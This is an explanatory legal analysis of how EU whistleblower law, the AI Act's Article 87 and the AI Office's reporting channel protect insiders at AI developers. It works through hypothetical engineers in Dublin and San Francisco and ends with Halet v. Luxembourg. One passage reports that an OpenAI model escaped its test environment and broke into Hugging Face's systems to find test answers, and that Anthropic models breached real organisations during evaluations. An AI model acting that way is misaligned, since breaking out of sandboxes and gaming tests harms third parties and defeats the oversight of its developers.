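In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for the Irish subsidiary of an AI developer, which has 300 staff. In January 2026 she finds training records showing that the company has used medical conversations it had told users it would delete. Privacy is a listed area, and the records give her reasonable grounds. The time limits here are the Directive's. The amended version of Ireland's own act, which dates from 1 January 2023 according to Kerry County Council's *Protected Disclosures*, differs in some details.

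She reports through the internal channel on Monday 12 January. The company has until 19 January to acknowledge the report and does so on 16 January, which gives it until 16 April to provide feedback. If it had sent no acknowledgement, the three months would have run from 19 January. She receives no feedback by 16 April.

On 20 April she reports to the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator. She could have gone there in January without losing any protection. If she had not known which authority to choose, she could have reported to a commissioner who is the recipient of last resort for certain reports under Irish law (Law Reform Commission, *Protected Disclosures Act 2014*, 2014). The regulator acknowledges her report on 27 April. The Directive does not specify when an authority's three months begin, but if they run from the acknowledgement, as they do for a company, they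 end on 27 July.

By then the regulator has done nothing and has given no reason for needing longer. On 28 July she gives the records to a newspaper. She meets the conditions of Article 15, so she keeps her protection.

She would normally have lost protection if she had gone to the newspaper on 17 April, the day after the company missed its deadline, because a whistleblower can normally go to the press only after a report to an authority has gone unanswered. She would also normally have lost protection by publishing in June, while the regulator still had time to respond. If the regulator had justified a six-month period, she would have had to wait until 27 October.

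If she had learned in February that managers were deleting the training records, she could have argued that the regulator had little prospect of dealing with the breach and gone to the press immediately. But a court would have decided whether her belief was reasonable only after she had acted on it.

Reporting to the regulator on 12 January would have been her quickest ordinary route to the press, allowing her to publish after about three months instead of six and a half. An insider who doubts that the company will act therefore loses time by reporting internally. A developer can release a product, and change it several times, while the deadlines run.

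### Retaliation and its remedies

Article 19 bans retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. It gives 15 groups of examples, from dismissal and demotion to bad references, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. None mentions shares, but the list includes financial loss and is not exhaustive, so the ban should also cover cancelling the engineer's equity or shutting her out of a share sale because of her report.

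The engineer would struggle to prove why the company dismissed her, because the company writes the personnel file. Article 21 therefore reverses the burden of proof. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had justified grounds. A company that had documented poor work before the report could still win, because employers remain free to take decisions that the report did not prompt (recital 44).

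National courts must be able to order interim relief, such as suspending a dismissal until the case ends. This could matter greatly to someone whose unvested shares would otherwise lapse. Whistleblowers are also entitled to full compensation under national law, which according to recital 94 can include lost future income and legal costs as well as past wages. Recital 95 notes the risk that larger employers will routinely pay compensation instead of reinstating whistleblowers. Frontier developers could afford to do this more easily than most companies.

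The Directive does not provide for rewards like those the American SEC pays. Member states must ensure that whistleblowers have access to free, independent advice and, in some proceedings, legal aid. They may also offer financial or psychological support.

Under Article 24, no agreement, company policy or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights. This specifically includes agreements to take future disputes to private arbitration. If the Dublin engineer signed a non-disclosure agreement when she was hired, she must still keep the company's research plans confidential, but the agreement cannot stop her from making a report that meets the Directive's conditions.

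### The shield against lawsuits

A company that cannot lawfully dismiss a whistleblower may sue them instead. Article 21 has separate rules for what the whistleblower revealed and how they got it.

A whistleblower is not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, even if it turns out not to have been. But the test applies to each piece of information, and recital 91 excludes "superfluous" material from protection. The Dublin engineer can hand over the records showing that the company used the medical conversations, but if she adds the design of the next model and a list of customers, the company can sue her over those. It is hard to think of a report that would require copying a model's weights. The engineer may not always know what the regulator needs, so a cautious course is to send the core evidence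 first and let the regulator ask for more.

Whistleblowers are not liable for acquiring or accessing information unless doing so was a crime in its own right. Recital 92 would protect, for example, someone who copies documents and takes them off the premises in breach of contract, reads a colleague's emails, or opens files they do not normally use at work. Hacking and physical trespass, where they are crimes, remain punishable under national law.

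That line is hard to apply inside an AI company, where most evidence is on shared computer systems. An engineer who uses her own account to open another team's folder is probably protected. One who borrows a colleague's password may have committed a crime, depending on national law. Even then, the recital preserves her separate defence against lawsuits over the disclosure, so she might be charged for using the password and still defeat the company's claim over the published records.

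According to the European Commission, about half the member states have written this rule into their law incorrectly, mostly by leaving out the requirement that the crime be separate. If taking a document can itself count as the crime, little of the immunity remains. French law is clearer. According to a summary by Ucanss, a federation of French social security bodies, it gives criminal immunity to a whistleblower who takes documents containing information they learned lawfully and then reports that information under the statute.

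Article 21(7) extends the protection to lawsuits for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of data protection rules and disclosure of trade secrets, among others. The whistleblower can rely on the report to ask the court to dismiss the case. Recital 97 puts the burden on the company to prove that the whistleblower did not meet the Directive's conditions. If the engineer had wrongly accused the company of lying to its users, a defamation claim should still fail, provided that she had reasonable grounds for the accusation and needed to make it to reveal the breach.

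Because this is a defence, the engineer can use it only after being sued. The engineer must still find a lawyer, and how soon a judge can dismiss the case depends on national procedure. Most member states have also narrowed the defence, for example by excluding people who help whistleblowers, certain types of lawsuit or public disclosures. Excluding public disclosures leaves whistleblowers who go to the press unprotected, and they are the people a company has most reason to sue.

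A disclosure of trade secrets that meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions counts as lawful under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, so the company cannot claim damages for it. The separate defence in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive is broader because it is not confined to listed areas of EU law and sets no extra conditions for going to the press. It could therefore help an engineer who reveals that a developer broke its own published safety policy but no law on the Whistleblower Directive's list.

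Article 5 is weaker in two other respects. It depends on the person's purpose, so a company can dispute their motives. It also protects only against claims under trade secret law. An engineer who relied on it alone could win the trade secrets case and still lose her job, and she would have no reversed burden of proof to help her get it back.

### Penalties for retaliation and for false reports

Article 23 requires states to punish people who obstruct a report, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits (those meant to harass) or reveal a whistleblower's identity. It also requires penalties for whistleblowers who knowingly report or publish false information, and compensation for the damage they cause. The states set the amounts.

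Germany's act, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), relies mainly on administrative fines. *Die Sanktionierung von Ordnungswidrigkeiten nach dem Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (Szesny and Hoppe, 2023) discusses section 40, which sets out these fines. The maximum for obstructing a report or retaliating is €50,000, or €500,000 for a company. A company without an internal channel risks a fine of up to €20,000, according to the German compliance firm projekt29. Knowingly publishing false information also carries a fine of up to €20,000. This fine applies only to public disclosures, but a deliberately false accusation made to an authority can be a crime under the general criminal code.

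France has criminal penalties for obstructing or retaliating against whistleblowers, and a longer maximum prison sentence for knowingly false accusations. Anyone who obstructs a report faces up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. *Amendement n° CL163* (Denaja, 2016), which a parliamentary committee adopted, proposed this penalty. Retaliation against a whistleblower can count as discrimination, which carries up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. Ucanss also lists a civil fine of €60,000 for abusive or delaying practices. Under Article 226-10 of the Penal Code, accusing a specific person of something the accuser knows to be wholly or partly untrue carries up to five years in prison and a €45,000 fine.

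The Dublin engineer's managers could face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000 for penalising her, according to the Law Reform Commission's text of the Irish act. An employer that fails to set up a required reporting channel faces the same maximum. A whistleblower who knowingly reports something false also commits an offence.

These penalties for false reports should not affect honest whistleblowers, since the state has to show that the whistleblower knew the information was false. Under Recital 102, the penalties must also be proportionate so that they do not deter potential whistleblowers. Employers can fairly ask for some penalty, since a malicious report can damage a manager's career before anyone disproves it.

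But insiders decide whether to report before they know what an investigation will find. The company has most of the documents, and a long report will often contain a detail its author is unsure of. An engineer who reads that a "partly untrue" accusation can lead to prison may worry that a doubtful detail will later look like a lie. She can reduce the risk by separating what she saw from what she infers.

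In Germany, the damages may worry whistleblowers more than the fine. Section 38 of the German act makes a whistleblower liable for the harm caused by a false report if they made it intentionally or through gross negligence. Gross negligence is easier to prove than a deliberate lie, and the act sets no upper limit on the damages. A developer whose shares fell after a false accusation could claim far more than €20,000. An insider who was that careless would probably have lacked reasonable grounds anyway, but insiders have to predict what a judge would consider grossly negligent.

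There is no good evidence on how many honest reports these rules prevent. The European Commission's 2024 review examined the text of the national laws, not how they work in practice. The rules are probably a weaker deterrent than the fear of retaliation and the doubts about follow-up that Beri and Baker found. They are most likely to matter to insiders who have seen part of the evidence and cannot get the rest.

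By contrast, several states set fines for employers that the European Commission thought too low to deter anyone. Even Germany's maximum fine for a company, €500,000, is less than the value of the shares most Anthropic employees held when the company listed.

### How well the member states have carried it out

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met the December 2021 deadline. Eight more states followed in 2022 and thirteen in 2023. By June 2024 all 27 had adopted a law, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU*.

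The Commission took six of the late states to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Court ruled against Poland in April 2024 and against the other five on 6 March 2025. The press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025), gives the lump sums:

| Member state | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Germany | €34,000,000 |
| Czech Republic | €2,300,000 |
| Hungary | €1,750,000 |
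| Estonia | €500,000, plus €1,500 a day if still in breach |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 |

Germany blamed its missed deadline on the 2021 election and a dispute between the two chambers of its parliament. eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties* explains that the Court rejected this because a state cannot use domestic circumstances to excuse missing an EU deadline. Estonia's daily penalty may never have fallen due, since its law had taken effect the previous September. The penalties are paid to the Commission, so someone who lost their job in Germany for making a report in 2022, before the German law existed, gets nothing from them.

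The Court punished states for transposing the Directive late, but many of the national laws now in place are faulty. The European Commission also found that several states require whistleblowers to have acted in good faith to be protected from liability. Several have weakened the reversed burden of proof, for example by making the whistleblower first produce evidence that the employer acted because of the report. One state applies the reversal for only two years, and some provide no clear right to interim relief.

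According to the review, a large majority of member states also protect reports in areas that the Directive does not require. Several cover all breaches, or all serious breaches, of national law that may harm the public interest. An AI engineer in one of those states may be protected when reporting something outside the Directive's list.

Later assessments are similar. *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), by the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, which is run by campaigners for whistleblowers, concluded in April 2026 that no member state yet complied fully. *Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026), also published that April, compared each national law with 20 standards of good practice. Some of these standards come from international norms rather than the Directive, so a low score does not always mean that a state has broken EU law. According to the Government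 Accountability Project's press release for the study, *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026), only half of EU countries had explicit whistleblower protection before the Directive.

The Monitor also complained that the Commission had taken action over late laws but not faulty ones. There is at least one partial exception. Pravda's *Brusel spustil konanie voči Slovensku* reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against Slovakia over a law to replace its whistleblower protection office, because it believed the law would weaken the office's independence and the conditions for protection. Slovakia's constitutional court had already suspended the law, and the government later dropped the plan.

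The Commission was required to submit a full evaluation of the Directive to the European Parliament by 17 December 2025 but postponed it to 2026. It collected responses to a public questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April, according to *A Critical Moment for Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). The evaluation must consider whether to extend the Directive to further areas of law.

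Lack of data will make that work harder. States must send the Commission yearly figures on external reports and the resulting investigations, but only if the figures are available centrally. They need not count internal reports or record what happened to the people who made them. In June 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, adopted its own *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*. It calls for systematic data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up. Until states collect such data, an engineer in Dublin cannot find out how often people who met the Directive's deadlines kept their jobs.

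## Article 87 of the EU AI Act and the AI Office's reporting channel

Article 87 of the AI Act is a single sentence that applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. An engineer who reports a breach of the AI Act therefore has the same rights, and must meet the same conditions, as one who reports a breach of privacy law. Recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* prints beside the article, adds almost nothing to this.

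Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Article 113, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, lists the parts of the Act that started on other dates, and Chapter IX, which contains Article 87, is not among them.

A few days earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so Article 87 is unchanged. They also don't change Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, or Article 101, which sets those companies' fines.

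The Omnibus changed what counts as a reportable breach by postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Someone who finds in late 2026 that a recruitment tool fails those requirements has not yet found a breach. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, but a company with a year left to comply can reply that it will meet the requirements in time.

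The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A warning like the ones xAI's safety staff reportedly gave would now be good evidence that the output was foreseeable, and if managers ignored it, an insider could report a breach of the Act.

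### Whether the Directive already covered AI

The protection of insiders who reported problems before August 2026 depends on whether the Directive already covered AI. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that it did, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the Directive already covered product safety. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), however, the Commission said that protection would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, although some cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security could already qualify.

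The Commission's view fits the text better. The Directive's annex identifies the product safety laws it covers, and the AI Act, which the EU adopted five years later, is not among them. Article 87 would also have had little purpose if the Directive already covered the Act. But AIWI's argument is reasonable, since the Act borrows many of its mechanisms from product law, including conformity assessments and the CE mark. An insider who relied on that argument in early 2026 could say they had reasonable grounds to believe the Directive covered their report.

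Koivula, of the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), and Koch, of AIWI, argue more modestly that many AI problems also involve breaches of other laws on the Directive's list. The Dublin engineer who found that her company had trained a model on medical conversations it had promised to delete could rely on privacy law alone. These older routes remain available because Article 2 of the AI Act leaves other EU rules on privacy, consumer protection and product safety in place. They are most useful in member states that have not updated their whistleblower laws.

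Article 87 makes the most difference for duties that exist only in the AI Act. For example, Article 53 requires model providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. If an employee knew that the summary left out a collection of pirated books, a report about the omission would have been hard to fit within the Directive before August 2026, because copyright is not on the Directive's list. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office has written to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries.

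### Five concerns an insider might report

The strictest duties for model providers apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

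An engineer who finds that any contractor's account can copy the weights of such a model can report this, because Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Koivula and Koch use the same breach as their example of a protected report. Adequacy is a matter of judgment, and the company's security staff may honestly disagree with her, but she needs only reasonable grounds. The company has a strong interest in keeping the details secret, since they would help a thief, but she can usually show the problem by describing who has access, without including passwords or the steps of an attack.

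A false statement to the AI Office is also reportable. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model provider, and the Commission can fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. If a company claims to use a safeguard that it has switched off, an employee may be the only person who can tell the AI Office. A false statement to customers may break consumer law, but it does not breach Article 91.

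It is doubtful whether an insider can report that a company has broken its own safety framework. The framework is the company's own document, so breaking it is not in itself an infringement of the Act. But the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, asks providers to write a safety framework and follow it, and providers can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55. If a company skips a test it uses to assess a systemic risk, the omission is evidence that it has also failed in its legal duty. A company that breaks a promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research has probably not breached the Act.

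The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", which weakens the evidence. A company that follows the code is not presumed to comply with the Act, nor does departing from it prove a breach. A careful insider would therefore cite the duty in Article 55 and use the framework as supporting evidence. If a developer cut its safety tests from months to days, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2025, an insider could now report that the testing fell short of the state of the art, which is the standard Article 55 sets for evaluations.

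The law is least clear about reports of danger from a model that only the company's own staff use, and Koivula and Koch think it uncertain whether such reports would qualify for protection. The uncertainty arises because a model provider's duties depend on placing the model on the EU market. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point.

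The Act treats AI systems, the products built around models, somewhat differently from models. A system can fall under the Act if a company puts it into service for its own use in the EU. A coding assistant that runs only in San Francisco is therefore probably outside the Act. If the company's Dublin office starts using it, the rules on systems may apply, but the duties in Article 55 may not, because they concern models.

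Recital 97 of the Act supports this reading but limits it. It exempts a provider's own model from the model duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that monitors a public chatbot for misuse is arguably essential to the service. An insider also has a better case if the company has already released a version of the same model, since Article 55 extends to risks from a model's development.

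Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show why these distinctions may matter. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of test answers. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security evaluations because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. An insider who knew of such an incident before the company announced it would have a good case for reporting it if the model was already on the EU market. If the model was unreleased, the company could rely on the exclusion for testing. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether an accidental breach of another company's systems counts as such a test.

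Article 87 does not cover a grave danger that breaks no rule. Article 55 narrows this gap, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, security and society as a whole, whether or not legislators foresaw them. If staff discover that a released model has a new and dangerous ability and managers refuse to look into it, the refusal is probably a breach. If managers assess the danger, record their reasons and choose safeguards that staff consider weak, there may be only a disagreement. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, which released a model with safeguards its own staff thought easy to defeat, would be somewhere between the two.

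Providers of smaller models that do not meet the test for systemic risk have no such general duty, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. An insider who sees a danger in either case must find another law that the company has broken. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects some reports of danger even if the conduct is legal.

The AI Office invites reports that go beyond what the Directive protects. In its announcement, as AIWI quotes it, the Office also welcomes information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An insider who reports in good faith a danger that breaches no law could have no claim under the Directive if the company dismissed them. The Office's promise of confidentiality would still apply, and AIWI expects the Office to give feedback on such reports too.

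### How the AI Office's channel works

The AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). AIWI calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

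People can use the tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. For example, someone who reports a small firm's recruitment software to the AI Office can expect a referral to the right national channel.

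Whistleblowers can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. The tool creates a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask questions and give updates without learning the whistleblower's name, according to the European Commission's page about the tool. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. This restriction also helps companies, because a report about weak security could be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted to exploit it.

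A whistleblower who stays anonymous to the AI Office may still be identified by their employer. Under the Omnibus, a company facing a decision about one of its AI systems has a right to see the AI Office's file. This right excludes confidential information, but the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove the infringement, and that evidence may point to the whistleblower. Koivula and Koch also warn that employers may monitor work devices, and advise insiders to use their own devices when researching their options.

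Accounts of the deadlines differ slightly. Pingen says the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. AIWI says the AI Office confirms receipt within seven days, the same period as in the Directive. Both give three months for feedback, or six in exceptional cases. The feedback deadline matters more because an insider who has heard nothing by then may be able to go to the press under Article 15 of the Directive.

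The European Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports. The AI Office has few people to act on them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. Doubts about follow-up were a common deterrent in Beri and Baker's study, so a slow response to early reports could discourage later ones.

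The AI Office has two other channels, neither of them anonymous. Any person or organisation, including customers, can use its complaints tool if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* notes that complainants need no professional connection to the company. The other channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, is for companies that build products on another company's model.

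| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | General-purpose AI models, and AI systems the AI Office supervises | Yes, if the user wishes |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build on another provider's model | Model providers' duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |

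The European Commission expressly excludes Articles 53 to 55 from the complaints tool. A member of the public who suspects that a company is failing to secure its most powerful model therefore cannot complain through that tool, but anyone who works for the company, including a cleaner, could use the whistleblower tool.

### The fines a report can lead to

A model provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limits apply to a misleading answer to a request under Article 91.

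The limits are higher for prohibited practices, such as violating the new ban on sexual images. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives them as 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million. Under the Omnibus, a company that defies certain orders about an AI system can also face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thought that an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a fine. The AI Office does not pay rewards, so whistleblowers receive no share of any fine.

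These sums are far larger than the penalties for retaliation. Germany's maximum of €500,000 is one-thirtieth of the lower limit for a breach by a model provider. A company that thought it could prevent a report by intimidating its staff would risk a much smaller penalty than the one the report might bring. The threat of a large fine encourages companies to comply with the Act, but it also gives those that have not complied a reason to keep their insiders quiet.

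### When national law has not caught up

Some national whistleblower laws protect only reports on listed subjects. If the list omits the AI Act, it is uncertain whether an employee can rely on Article 87 against a private employer, because the article is part of a regulation but refers to a directive. A regulation binds companies directly, but the Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party.

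The employee could argue that, for reports about AI, Article 87 makes the Directive's rules part of the AI Act and so binds the employer to them directly. The argument is strongest for rules with precise content, such as the presumption that harm after a report was retaliation. It is weaker for the ban on retaliation, because Article 19 of the Directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation and does not address employers.

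The employer would argue that Article 87 only adds a subject to the Directive's list, and that the Directive still needs national law to take effect. That is probably the more natural reading, since the Directive presents most of its protections, including the presumption, as measures for member states to take. But this reading would leave some employees without the protection Article 87 is meant to provide, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

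An employee who loses that argument could still ask the court to interpret national law in line with EU law, which it must do as far as the wording allows. A judge might then read a general reference to product safety as including the AI Act, but could not do so if the list were clearly closed. The employee could also sue the state for failing to update its law, but that would take years and would not restore the job.

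In many countries the problem hardly arises. Ireland's act protects reports of failures to comply with almost any legal obligation, including those under the AI Act. It also covers danger to anyone's health or safety, so the Dublin engineer might be protected if she reported a grave risk that no AI rule forbids. She would have to choose the recipient carefully. Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office opened its channel, noted that Ireland had not designated an authority to receive reports about AI. They also expected reports to national authorities, which can refer cases to the EU, to receive stronger protection than direct reports to an EU body.

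Germany's act does list the subjects it covers. CMS's *AI update for employers*, a law firm's guide, reports that a draft bill of 4 August 2025 would add breaches of the AI Act to that list, in section 2(1), so the drafters evidently thought the existing list insufficient. An employee in Germany should check whether the amendment has taken effect before relying on it. Until it has, it would be better to connect the report to a subject already on the list, such as data protection or product safety. The act also covers breaches punishable by a fine if the rule protects life or health, which could help with some reports about dangerous AI.

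CMS advises German employers to prepare their internal channels for reports about AI. It presents this as an opportunity, because an employee who trusts the internal channel is less likely to go to the authorities, which spares the company an official audit and damage to its reputation. This is fair if the company uses the channel to fix problems and not merely to contain them.

### An employee in California

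Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that her employer, which places its models on the EU market, has misled the AI Office about its security. The AI Act applies to the company wherever it is based, so the researcher has evidence of a breach of EU law. She can report it through the AI Office's channel, which AIWI confirms is open to people outside the EU.

If the company dismisses her for it, she will probably have no claim under the Directive. AIWI says that protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch describe slightly broader coverage, which includes people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. A colleague who had transferred from the Dublin office and kept an Irish contract might therefore have protection that the researcher lacks, even if both had seen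 the same documents and sent the same report.

American law may fill part of the gap. If the false statement also misled investors, the researcher may qualify for protection as an SEC whistleblower. She would have to report to the SEC separately, because her report to the AI Office would not count. AIWI says that reporting to the AI Office would not automatically forfeit her rights. This route does not help with safety problems unrelated to investors.

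If the researcher sends internal test data to the AI Office, her employer could also sue her in California over trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for disclosures to "Federal, State, or local" officials, which on an ordinary reading means American ones, so the immunity might not protect her. She can reduce the risk by taking the documents to an American lawyer first, which the immunity covers.

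AIWI still thinks an American might use the channel because of the AI Office's expertise, its confidentiality and its power to enforce the Act. It compares the channel to the SEC's programme, which made a fifth of its 2021 awards to people outside the United States. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because those people could hope for a payment that would make the risk worth taking. The researcher in San Francisco would depend almost entirely for protection on her employer not finding out who she was.

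### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The Code of Practice offers such employees a promise from the company itself. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture" and gives examples. One is telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making the policy easy to find. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives a competent authority information about systemic risks from the company's models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, poor evaluations and legal action.

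This commitment goes further than Article 87 in two respects. It covers information about systemic risks, whether or not the company has broken a rule, and it is not limited to people with European contracts. Under its terms, a signatory should not dismiss the researcher in San Francisco for telling the AI Office about a serious danger.

But the researcher could not easily enforce it. The code lists non-retaliation as an example of good practice, not as a separate commitment, and gives employees no right to compensation or reinstatement. The AI Office could consider retaliation when judging whether a company manages its risks properly. That might lead to awkward questions for the company, but it would not get the researcher her job back. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

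## Halet v. Luxembourg: a 1,000-euro fine for a disclosure in the public interest

The European Convention on Human Rights can protect a whistleblower even when the employer has broken no law. The Convention is a treaty between 46 countries, including every EU member state, and its Article 10 guarantees freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution, hears complaints that a state has violated the Convention. Its leading judgment on whistleblowers is *Halet v. Luxembourg*, which its Grand Chamber of 17 judges delivered on 14 February 2023.

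### Sixteen documents from PwC

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC. The firm prepared tax returns for multinational companies and obtained advance rulings from the tax authority on how it would tax them. Halet said his work was central to this business, while the government described him as an administrative employee who collected, scanned and sent out returns.

Halet's colleague at PwC, an auditor whom the judgment calls A.D., copied 45,000 pages the day before he left the firm in October 2010 and gave them to a television journalist the following summer. The pages showed that well-known companies had obtained very favourable tax deals. The resulting programme aired in May 2012, and ten days later Halet contacted the journalist and offered more documents. That autumn he passed on 14 tax returns and two covering letters by saving them as drafts in an email account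 whose password both men had. The journalist used some of them in a second programme in 2013. In November 2014 an association of investigative journalists published all 16 documents online along with A.D.'s files, a leak that became known as LuxLeaks.

PwC identified Halet through an internal investigation. In a December 2014 settlement, PwC limited its claim against him to a symbolic one euro, but he had to let it register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. PwC dismissed him the same month. After PwC filed a criminal complaint, a Luxembourg court convicted him in June 2016 of theft from his employer, computer fraud and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences. The court gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine.

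The appeal court dropped the prison sentence in 2017 but upheld the fine. Luxembourg's whistleblower provisions did not cover the case, so the judges applied Article 10 directly. They accepted that Halet had acted in good faith and that the documents were genuine. But they thought the tax returns added nothing "essential, new and previously unknown" to a debate that A.D. had already started, and concluded that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest.

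A.D. had more success under Article 10. In January 2018 Luxembourg's highest court ruled that a whistleblower's defence had to cover taking the documents as well as handing them over, since it would otherwise be ineffective. The appeal court then acquitted him over the tax documents. Article 10 can therefore help a whistleblower in a national court, without a case in Strasbourg.

Halet lost his final appeal in Luxembourg on the day A.D. won his, and applied to Strasbourg that May. A chamber of seven judges ruled against him in 2021 by five votes to two. The Grand Chamber then ruled in his favour by twelve votes to five.

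### The six criteria

The Court took its test from the case of Iacob Guja, who headed the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He lost his job in 2003 after newspapers published his disclosures about political pressure on the office, according to Weber's *Court rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower*. The European Court of Human Rights' press release *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008) reports that the Court unanimously found that Moldova had violated Article 10.

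In that judgment the Court set out six criteria: whether the whistleblower had another channel for reporting, how far the information serves the public interest, whether it is authentic, how much harm the disclosure does, whether the whistleblower acted in good faith, and how severe the penalty is. None ranks above the others, and the Court considers all six before it decides.

An employee should normally report first to a superior or a competent authority, and go to the public only as a last resort. In *Halet* the Court explained that a whistleblower may go directly to an outside recipient, including the press where necessary, when the problem is the employer's normal and lawful activity. PwC's tax work was legal and was its ordinary business, so Halet could not have expected a manager to stop it.

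Halet met the authenticity and good faith criteria because nobody disputed that the documents were genuine or that he had acted without seeking profit. Both criteria can be decisive in other cases. A whistleblower must check the information as far as circumstances allow, but can keep their protection if it still turns out to be wrong. A personal grievance or the hope of gain counts against them, which is not the case under the Whistleblower Directive. *Yo-Yo Back and Forth*, an article in the journal European Public Law, criticises the Court for applying these two criteria inconsistently.

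The Court distinguished three kinds of information that may be in the public interest. The case for disclosure is strongest when the information reveals unlawful conduct, weaker when it reveals conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and weakest when it concerns a matter that provokes public debate about whether it does harm. The Court described this last kind mainly in terms of how public authorities work, but added that information about private companies can also be of public interest.

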